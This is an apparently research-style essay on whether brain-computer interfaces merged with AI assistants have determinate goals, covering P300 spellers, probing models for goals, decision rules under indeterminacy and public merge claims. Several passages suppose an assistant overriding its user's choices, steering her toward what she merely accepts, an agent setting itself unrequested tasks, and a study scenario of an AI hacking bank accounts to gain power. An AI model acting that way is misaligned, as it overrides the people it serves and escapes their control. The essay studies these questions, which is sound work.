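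In 2026, Gorenshtein and colleagues ran a large replacement test on a P300 speller, a device for typing with brain signals. It flashes characters on a screen and detects the brain's response to the one the user is looking for. According to Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026), the researchers used recordings of 3,373 selections by 47 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually causes paralysis. They kept the brain signals fixed and combined them with 25 language models, the largest of which had 46.7 billion parameters.

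On average, the language model accounted for 8.6% of the shift in the system's probabilities, and the brain signals accounted for the rest. The language model's median share was 2.9%, so it mattered little in most cases and much more in a few. In 4.4% of selections, the combined system chose the correct character when the brain signals alone would have led to the wrong one.

These percentages measure influence, which doesn't show whose goal prevails. Suppose a user has typed "q", and her brain signals favour "e" over "u" by 3 to 1. A language model that favours "u" by 99 to 1 will reverse the choice, making "u" the favourite by 33 to 1. The model has corrected an error if she wanted to write "quiet", but it has overridden her choice if she wanted to write "Qeqertarsuaq", a town in Greenland. The arithmetic is the same either way, so researchers would have to test rare words separately to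 learn whether the system writes what she wants or replaces unusual words with common ones.

### Tests that change what they measure

Gorenshtein and colleagues could compare 25 models fairly because recorded signals don't react to a model's predictions. Live users do react, and may change how they think once they notice what the model predicts. Yesil Science points out that a study of old recordings can't capture this.

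*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) provides evidence of such reactions from people who used a joystick to guide a robot through shelving and sorting tasks. The robot inferred each user's goal from their joystick movements. The researchers varied the feedback users received about this guess, but kept the robot's inference method and the surroundings the same. The feedback affected how often the guess changed, so users must have moved the joystick differently. An observer who inferred users' goals from their movements would therefore have got different results with different feedback, although the users were trying to do the same tasks.

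Conflict tests face the same difficulty. Suppose a person wants to move a cursor to the target on the right, and the assistant pulls it left. In the first 20 attempts, the cursor goes right 8 times. The person learns to aim further right, and in the last 20 attempts it goes right 17 times. An experimenter who saw only the first 20 attempts would conclude that the assistant's goal governs, and would conclude the opposite from the last 20, even though neither the person's goal nor the assistant has changed. If the experimenter then installed a neutral assistant, the cursor would veer too far right until the person unlearned the habit.

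The system's goal can change over time, as a person's weight can, without being indeterminate. Experimenters can limit how much the test itself changes the system by mixing a few unannounced conflicts into ordinary attempts and preventing the assistant from learning during the test, but they can't stop the person from learning.

Over longer periods, an assistant can also undermine the user's lasting goals by continuing to adapt to signs of short-term success, such as quick acceptance or low effort. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) calls this *neuroadaptive overfitting*. Suppose correcting the cursor takes ten seconds, so the person often accepts tea when she wanted juice. If the assistant counts every acceptance as a success, it will steer towards tea more often. Her acceptance rate may stay high while the assistant gets worse at giving her what she wants.

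Nagarajan suggests feeding the same decoded brain signals to different assistants, so that any difference in the results must come from the assistance. Another suggestion is to withdraw the help gradually. If the person chooses juice more often as the help decreases, the assistant was probably responsible for some of her earlier choices of tea. But she might also choose differently because working alone is tiring, so comparing only full help with none could be misleading.

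Task scores can easily fail to show a shift in control. According to the editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, Douglas and colleagues found that giving robots more autonomy can reduce users' workload while preserving accuracy and efficiency.

Users' reports are better evidence of what they wanted than of whether they brought it about. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes earlier findings that more automation weakens people's sense of being the author of their actions. That sense also depends on timing. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, a robotic device helped people recover their grip when an object began to slip. They felt more in control when the help came after 400 or 500 milliseconds, about when they would have reacted themselves, than when it came sooner. A few reported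 a strong sense of control without noticing that they'd had any help, perhaps because they took the device's movements for their own.

### Goals as structures inside the system

If a goal is more than a pattern in behaviour, even perfect experiments on behaviour may not identify it. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs and desires were real structures inside a thinker. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this view *representationalism*. On this view, someone believes it is raining only if she has an internal state that represents rain and plays the right part in causing her reasoning and behaviour. If this view is right, two systems that behave identically could have different desires, and premise 1 of the argument for indeterminate goals would be false.

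Internal evidence can help only if there is a fact about what an internal state represents. On Fodor's account, that fact comes from how the state's causal connections depend on one another. Zebras and painted mules can both make someone think of zebras, but the mules do so only because zebras do, and not the other way round, so the thought represents zebras. Similarly, suppose a state inside the assistant steers the cursor towards the tea icon and sometimes, by mistake, towards a coffee icon that looks like it. If the state responds to the coffee icon only because it responds to the tea icon, and not the other way round, it represents tea.

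Fodor wrote about individual minds. If we extend his view to a person and an assistant working together, the pair has a desire of its own only if some state represents a goal and drives what they do together. A highlighted target on the screen might qualify, if both of them can move the highlight and the cursor always follows it. But the highlight also records the assistant's best guess about what the person wants, so it changes with the evidence as a belief should, while also directing action as a desire should.

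Many human-AI pairs may have no shared state of this kind, but only a goal in the person's brain and perhaps another in the assistant's program. Fodor's view would then imply that the components have determinate goals but the pair does not.

### Goals that depend on history

On Millikan's account, a part's function is whatever earlier versions of it did that explains why natural selection, or a similar process, preserved them. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A part's history can therefore show which of its effects is its function when its present behaviour can't. The account also allows for failure, since a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping.

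By this reasoning, we could say that the CoinRun program's function is to get coins, because it earned its reward by reaching them, and that it malfunctions when it runs past one. The test with the moved coin would then show how the program behaves but wouldn't establish its function.

Fodor objected that selection can't make such fine distinctions. Frogs snap at small dark specks, and where they evolved, nearly all such specks were flies, so a disposition to snap at specks would have been as successful as one to snap at flies. Likewise, every successful run through CoinRun in training both reached the coin and went right. A defender of Millikan can reply that it was flies that fed the frogs and coins that earned the reward. This reply identifies what the behaviour was good for, which may differ from what the frog or the program is trying to do.

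The relevant history of a human-AI pair might be how long it has lasted and why. Suppose the person has kept the same assistant for years because it brings the drinks she asks for. Because this explains why the pair has lasted, it may give the pair something like a function, even though nobody designed the two together. This reasoning goes beyond Millikan's own cases, and it wouldn't help with a new pair.

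### Probing a program for goals

An AI is much easier to inspect than a brain. Researchers often use a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict some fact from a model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the rules or the board. Probes trained on the model's internal activity predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

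This is good evidence that the model represents the board, but not that it has goals. Xu and Rivera (2024) used probes to look for goal-directedness itself. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method compares models trained with sparse feedback, such as a reward only for reaching a target, with models trained with dense feedback, such as a reward for every step in the right direction. The probe learns to distinguish them by their internal activity. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as corresponding to goal-directedness.

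A successful probe of this kind detects how a model was trained. It detects goals only if sparse feedback produces them and dense feedback doesn't, which is open to question. It also wouldn't show which goal a model has, such as whether the assistant is aiming for the left target or for tea.

Rajcic and Søgaard object more broadly that different systems may pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They add that part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut who thinks she is travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, even if nothing in her head connects the two.

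To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes to examine a network's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to inputs) and identify which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks don't directly encode goals.

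The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It multiplies by 6 if the weights are 2 and 3 or −2 and −3, and by −6 if they are 2 and −3 or −2 and 3. Neither weight alone indicates whether the network multiplies by 6 or −6, but their product does. A probe can therefore miss information that the weights contain. Someone could probably have identified many of the networks' tasks just by running them on examples of both tasks. Xu and Rivera's probes also use a model's activity while it is working, which may be easier to interpret than raw weights.

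More seriously, a system might act purposefully without storing its goal anywhere. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracked the animals' progress through a task and applied to several possible outcomes. If an assistant worked in the same way, a probe might show that it was close to its goal without identifying the goal.

### Whether a language model has goals of its own

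If the assistant is a language model, it is also unclear whether it has any goals to contribute. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world but leave open whether they have desires. The best evidence that they have desires comes from coding agents, which break a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails.

They think instability is the most serious threat to this view. A slight change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see all its behaviour as serving one goal. An agent also takes objectives from its user's instructions, and its behaviour reflects a mixture of initial training, later fine-tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests, with no clear order of priority among them.

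Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or it may be that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

The replies have different implications for a composite. If every conversation creates a new agent, a person who starts a new conversation each morning becomes part of a new composite each time, unless something such as a record of her preferences carries over. If the model always wants to please her, its goal may be hard to distinguish from her own. The difference could show when she asks whether her cough sounds serious, because she wants the truth but a reassuring answer might please her more.

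Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models have the intentions needed to mean anything. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say her statement was false, because she meant the animal. What her words mean therefore depends partly on her intention.

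They argue that a language model has no such intention. It encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word means an animal or sports equipment. It is trained only to predict pieces of text, so if it intends anything, it intends to make that prediction.

Neither reason is decisive. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a word starts with the same numbers in every context, but later stages of processing adjust them to fit the surrounding words. "Bat" can therefore end up with different numbers in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. Also, a process that selects for one thing can produce a system that aims at another. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people often act with other aims, such as making a cup of tea. Training a model to predict text may likewise lead it to represent what the text is about, as the Othello model represented the board.

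Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this "board" only summarises which moves tend to follow which. But by their own account, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. The dispute therefore depends on whether a model's internal states represent bats and train stations or only patterns in text, which better probes could help to determine.

Their argument also concerns meaning more than goals in general. An assistant could prefer left targets without meaning anything by its words. If they are right, though, some composites are simpler than they look. Suppose a person uses a speech implant to talk about a bat, and a language model supplies some of the words. Her intention can settle which kind of bat the sentence is about, because the model has no competing intention.

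### From the components' goals to the composite's

Suppose all this research established for certain that the person wants juice, which is on the right, and that the assistant wants the cursor to go left. It still wouldn't follow that the composite wants either. We would also need a rule for deriving the composite's goal from facts about its components.

One possible rule uses *causal sensitivity*. Under this rule, the composite's goal is the goal of whichever component makes more difference to what happens. Suppose experiments give these probabilities that the cursor will go left:

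| | Assistant favours left | Assistant favours right |
|---|---|---|
| Person wants left | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Person wants right | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The probability that the cursor goes left is 0.55 higher when the person wants left instead of right, whichever target the assistant favours. It is 0.35 higher when the assistant favours left instead of right. When the two favour different targets, the cursor goes to the person's target 60% of the time. The combined system's goal is therefore the person's, though not by a wide margin.

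The result can depend on which situations we count. Suppose a wheelchair user wins 95% of her conflicts with the assistant on open ground but only 10% of those near stairs. If a quarter of the conflicts happen near stairs, she wins about 74% overall, and if three-quarters do, she wins about 31%. A more informative description is that her goal governs on open ground and the assistant's governs near stairs. The rule also misses any goal that neither component has. Jørgensen and colleagues' actor and critic, for example, maximise reward together although neither aims to.

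Another possible rule uses the purpose of the design, so that the composite's goal is whatever its designers built it to achieve. This rule can handle the actor and critic, because the programmer put them together to earn reward. It also gives a clear account of mistakes. If engineers built the implant and the assistant to carry out the user's wishes, every unwanted movement to the left is a malfunction, however often it happens. The two rules agree about some systems and disagree about others:

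| System | Goal by causal sensitivity | Goal by purpose of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Built to serve the user, who wins most conflicts | the user's | the user's |
| Built to serve the user, but the assistant's bias wins most conflicts | the assistant's | the user's, badly pursued |
| Built to sell tea, but the user wins most conflicts | the user's | selling tea, badly pursued |

However, designers can have several purposes. The company that trained the model, the company that adapted it for implants and the clinician who set it up may have wanted different things, much as a language model's behaviour has several competing sources. Nobody designed the person, and if she connected a general-purpose assistant to her implant herself, the purpose of the combination may be hers, whatever the model's developers intended.

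Learning more about the components won't show which rule is correct, because supporters of each rule can accept the same facts about the components. A constraint like Lewis's eligibility might favour one rule, but it would need its own defence.

For some purposes the choice is easy. Someone predicting where the cursor will go should use causal sensitivity, and an engineer deciding what to repair should use the purpose of the design. The claim that the person's goal governs is about what happens in conflicts, so the evidence for it has to come from causal sensitivity. Showing that engineers designed a merged system to pursue human goals isn't enough, because such a system could still override its user every time they disagreed.

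## What can be said about a system whose goals are indeterminate

Even if several interpretations of a composite are still tied after experiments and brain recordings have eliminated all they can, some claims about its goals may be true. A claim is *determinately true* if it is true on every permissible interpretation, *determinately false* if it is true on none, and *indeterminate* if it is true on some and false on others.

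Philosophers developed this rule, which they call *supervaluationism*, mainly for vague words. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, mentions a reddish-orange patch. There are many reasonable places to draw the line between red and orange. The patch counts as red on some of these lines but not on others, so it is indeterminate whether the patch is red. But no reasonable line makes this patch red and a redder one orange, so it is determinately true that if this patch is red, the redder one is too. Applying the rule to a composite extends it to a new subject, with interpretations of the composite taking the place of reasonable lines.

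### Three claims about the cursor

The eight-target cursor reaches the person's target and the assistant's equally often when they conflict. Suppose three interpretations of it are equally good: it pursues the person's goal, the assistant's goal, or a blend that values both equally. In today's attempt, the person and the assistant both aim for the left target.

| Interpretation | It seeks a target | It seeks the left target | The person's goal governs |
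|---|---|---|---|
| Person's goal | true | true | true |
| Assistant's goal | true | true | false |
| Blend | true | true | false |

The first two claims are determinately true, even though it is indeterminate whether the person's goal governs. If the assistant aimed for the right-hand target instead, it would still be determinately true that the system seeks a target, but indeterminate whether it seeks the left-hand one.

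Even then, some claims that connect the two would be determinately true, such as "if the person's goal governs, the system seeks the left target". "Either the person's goal governs or it doesn't" would also be determinately true, because every interpretation makes one half or the other true. But there may still be no fact about which half is true.

A fourth interpretation treats the person and the assistant as two agents with no shared goal, so the composite seeks nothing. If this interpretation is also permissible, even the claim that the composite seeks a target is indeterminate. It would still be determinate that the person wants the left target, since that claim is about her alone.

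All this assumes that no better experiment would break the tie, since otherwise whether the person's goal governs is merely unknown.

### What advocates of merging have promised

The claim that humans would stay in charge after merging with AI means that the human's goal would govern the merged system. This is determinately true only if it is true on every permissible interpretation of the system. The same standard applies to the claim that the AI would be in charge.

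Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received an implant in January 2024 that lets him move a cursor by thought. Vance says people in Silicon Valley use "the Merge" for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

In a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk said there was "some argument for humans as a source of will". He described the limbic system as the primitive part of the brain that wants food and sex. The cortex, the thinking part, is much smarter, he said, but spends most of its effort trying to satisfy the limbic system. He said phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two. In a benign future, he suggested, AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

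To test this, we would need cases where the AI would otherwise do something different from what the person wants. If Musk's comparison is right, the person should usually win. But people also diet, keep appointments and stay faithful, so the cortex doesn't always obey, and we can't infer from the comparison how often the AI would overrule its user. Musk's description would also fit an AI that made someone happy by changing what she wants, as when the wheelchair user came to like her assistant's slower speed. A test would therefore have to compare what the AI does with what the person wanted before it began to influence her.

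Musk also said that Neuralink's long-term aspiration is to improve the "symbiosis" of humans and AI by letting them communicate faster. Otherwise, he said, a person would seem to an AI as slow as a tree. Whether faster communication gives a person more control depends on why the AI resists her. Suppose an assistant favours tea by 20 to 1, and one reading of her brain signals favours juice by 3 to 1. The assistant brings tea. A faster implant provides four independent readings, which together favour juice by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1. If the 20 to 1 was the assistant's guess about what she wanted, juice is now the favourite by about 4 to 1, so the assistant brings juice. If the assistant has its own preference for tea, it may bring tea even when it is certain that she wants juice. If Musk means that faster communication makes people win more of their conflicts with AI, his claim is testable,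 and it would be false of the assistant with its own preference.

Musk's more recent remarks are less relevant. *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026) reports that he said in June 2026 that the technology could give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities". Greater abilities would not necessarily give people more control over what the combined system does, just as a faster wheelchair does not necessarily give its user more say in where it goes.

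Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said more about why people should merge with AI than about who would be in control afterwards. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 blog post in which he guessed that humans would either give rise to digital intelligence and fade away or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". The article says that even a successful merge would be the end of humanity. Altman and the writer could disagree about this even if they agreed on every detail of the outcome, because Altman's sentence doesn't specify what makes a merge successful. If success means that something descended from us survives, a merge could succeed with the AI's goals governing. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports that Altman wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", which is a prediction only about pace.

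In January 2026, Altman and others launched Merge Labs, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. Chowdhry (2026), in *Merge Labs*, reports that it raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and other investors. Its stated mission is to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". But a person's ability can increase while her agency, by some measures, decreases. Suppose a woman completes 10 tasks a day without an assistant, all of which she thought of herself. With an assistant, she completes 50, of which the assistant thought of 30. She now initiates 20 tasks instead of 10, but these are only 40% of what is done in her name. Whether her agency has grown depends on whether we measure the number of tasks she initiates or their share of the total, and the mission statement can't be tested until the company chooses a measure.

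OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) is more specific about the method. OpenAI expects such interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Researchers could test this by asking users to record what they intend before each attempt. The test should include intentions to which the AI would assign a low probability, as with rare words on the P300 speller.

*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of what this might be like. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a company trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery, and predicts that AI will become "a natural, joyful extension of you". In her sketch of a morning in 2027, she looks at a chart and is confused by its labels. Conduit's model turns this vague thought into an instruction by predicting what she might say, and automatically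 sends it to an AI agent. Later, while making coffee, she briefly recalls what she wants to tell a job candidate at lunch the next day. The agent decides she should have an updated chart to show, and has one made.

She never asked for that chart. On one interpretation, the agent was carrying out her wish to impress the candidate, and on another it set itself a task she merely wouldn't mind. Conduit could switch off automatic sending on random days and count how many of the proposed instructions she approves. But people often approve ideas they would never have had, so a high count would show only that she is content with the results. Testing her on days when she wants something the model doesn't expect, such as leaving the chart alone, would be more informative.

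Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues explicitly that merging would preserve human control, on the grounds that it is hard to imagine how humans will keep their grasp on the world without a faster "fusion of man and machine". The argument needs a further premise, because a merged system could have a firm grasp on the world even if the human's goals had little influence on what it did.

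In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand control to AI at all. Mills first reported the dispute in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control", while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). They were discussing separate AI systems to which a society might hand its decisions. With a separate system, we can at least ask whether people can reverse a decision they dislike, but in a merged system the AI might also influence whether they dislike it.

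### Whether the same goals would persist in new situations

Merger proposals concern AI far more capable than any cursor assistant, so a test today may tell us little about what a merged system would do. Some people who work on AI risk see this as a weakness of the intentional stance in general. If "the system has this goal" means only that treating it as having the goal predicts its behaviour, then the evidence for the goal comes from situations we have already observed, none of which was a catastrophe. They question whether the same interpretation would keep working in a new situation where it predicts a catastrophe. On this view, we need other kinds of evidence, such as how the system works inside, what its training tends to produce, or how earlier systems changed as they became more capable.

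Defenders of the intentional stance can reply that we may require an interpretation to predict the system's behavior well in new situations, not just summarize its past behavior, and reject it if it fails. To find an interpretation that predicts well, we would need to make assumptions about the system's workings and training. These assumptions would help us judge which goals the system has without changing what it means to have a goal.

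The reply successfully defends the definition. Premise 1 of the argument for indeterminate goals already covers possible behaviour, so an interpretation that fits only the observed cases isn't the best one. But the practical point still holds, because observed behaviour alone doesn't show which interpretation will generalise. The evidence would underdetermine a system's goal in this way even if every system had a perfectly determinate one.

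Suppose the person wins all 1,000 of her conflicts with an assistant that can only push the cursor. Engineers then let the assistant choose which drinks appear on the screen. It offers tea, green tea, iced tea and mint tea, and she still wins every conflict over the cursor. An observer who had concluded from her record that her goal governs the system would have been right before the change but wrong after it. The observer could discover this by examining how the assistant chooses the menu, but not by watching another thousand cursor movements.

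### Choosing when there is no fact to find

Sometimes a person has to decide what to do even though the answer depends on something indeterminate. Williams discusses a man called Alpha who is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen invented. Someone called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars later if Alpha pays about $100 now, which he would otherwise spend on a party. Alpha cares only about himself. Williams gives the outcomes these values:

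| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

In the Cabinet, there is no hidden fact about whether Alpha would survive for him to be 50% confident about. If there were a 50% chance that he would survive, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting would have an expected value of −40, so he should invest. For the indeterminate case, Williams considers a rule called *Caprice*, which permits an option if it is best on at least one way of settling the indeterminate question, so Alpha may either invest or reject. Williams adds a second rule, *Randomize*, on which Alpha should pick between them at random, with chances that match the proportion of ways of settling the question that favour each.

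This is different from tossing a coin and agreeing to obey it. Even with a small payment for tossing, the coin has a value of 56 if Alpha is Omega, which is less than the 100 from investing. If he isn't, its value is −94, which is worse than the −90 from rejecting. Tossing the coin is not the best option in either case, so he must not do it. Williams admits that this preference for making the choice oneself is puzzling.

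Alpha's later choices must also fit his earlier ones. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal and return half the money. Taking the refund is best if Alpha isn't Omega. But if he invests and then cancels, he ends up with 5 or −95, when he could have had 10 or −90 by rejecting the deal at the start. Williams proposes that once Alpha has acted as though he will survive, he should keep doing so. In one version he only keeps his actions consistent, and in another he actually decides that he is Omega, knowing that the decision is arbitrary.

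Williams aims to show that such a pattern of choice can be rational, but is wary of recommending it for every kind of indeterminacy. Applying it to composites is a further step that requires care about which cases it covers. If two interpretations of a system imply different chances that it will empty its user's bank account, there is a fact about which is more accurate, and the user faces ordinary uncertainty. Williams's rules are relevant when the interpretations agree about what will happen and the user still cares whose goal governs.

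Suppose a woman writes letters through an implant, with an assistant that supplies much of the wording, and it is indeterminate whether the pair has her goal or the assistant's. A letter that expresses her own aims is worth 1 to her, and a letter that expresses the assistant's is worth −1. Each week she can send 20 letters as the pair produces them, send 13 after rewriting 6 of them by herself, or write 5 without the assistant. The 6 she rewrites express her own aims on either interpretation.

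| | Her goal governs | The assistant's goal governs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all 20 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Send 13, rewrite 6 | 13 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 6 |
| Write 5 alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If there were a fact about which goal governs and she gave each answer a credence of 0.5, she should choose the compromise, because it has the highest average. Under Williams's rules, she may send all 20 or write alone, but she may not choose the compromise, because it isn't best on either interpretation.

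That seems a strange conclusion for someone worried about losing control. A more cautious rule is to accept a design only if it is acceptable on every permissible interpretation. If she can tolerate anything above −5, this rule allows the compromise and writing alone, but excludes sending all 20. Williams mentions a similar rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi would also consider credences between the two interpretations, so he would not rule out the compromise, which is best at a credence of 0.5. But he would then choose the option with the best worst case, which is writing alone.

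Under the cautious rule, if she tolerates nothing below 0, she has to write alone and gives up 15 letters a week because of an interpretation that no fact makes true. The rule also becomes stricter as the list of permissible interpretations grows. If the list included Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, on which people always want the opposite of what they choose, everything that helped her on the ordinary interpretation would harm her on that one, and perhaps no design would pass. Anyone who uses the rule has to defend both the list and the standard of acceptability.

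The cautious rule still seems better than Williams's for a designer. Williams notes that a permissible choice might be reckless, and suggests that a rule like Levi's could describe how to avoid recklessness. Alpha risks only his own future, but a company that picked an interpretation at random would be picking it for all its customers.

Designers can also change the system, which Alpha cannot do. If engineers add a control that lets the user win nearly every conflict with the assistant, her goal may govern the system under every reasonable interpretation. This also has a drawback, since she will sometimes overrule the assistant when it is right about the stairs.

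### Who is responsible

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts don't need to wait for philosophers to decide whose goal a composite was pursuing, because legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of someone's inner state. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, and American statutes recognise contracts that software makes without anyone reviewing them. For those contracts, the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent.

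Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or companies without treating the system as a legal person. If we extend this to a composite, a court could hold the user, the provider or both responsible for a purchase even if it were indeterminate whose goal had governed it. But a ruling that the user intended the purchase wouldn't be evidence that her goal governed it, because the court may have had other reasons for the ruling, such as protecting the shop.

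Ordinary judgements of responsibility are also a poor guide to whose goal governs. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies in which British and American participants read a story about a user and an AI system that together caused financial losses by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how far each had caused the outcome and how much each was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the first study, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack. The 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42.

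The second study, with about 160 participants, varied what the AI decided for itself:

| What the AI decided | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants' ratings changed a lot when the AI itself chose to hack. They hardly changed further when it also chose the goal, even though it was then hacking to gain power for itself rather than to do what the user had asked.

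The ratings also depended on which party was human. In the third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did. Participants rated the person 83 for causality and the AI 57. They had also rated the person higher when the person gave the order. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, the ratings were 92 for the person and 25 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an instruction.

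Adding parties to the story mainly changed how people judged the user. The fourth study introduced a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Ratings of the user fell, most clearly when the user had asked only for money, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. The fifth study split the AI into two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, the user's causality rating was 25, compared with 51 among a different group of participants who read about a single AI system, even though the user did the same thing in both stories. A company might therefore make its customers seem less responsible for what they and its assistant do together by describing the assistant as two products.
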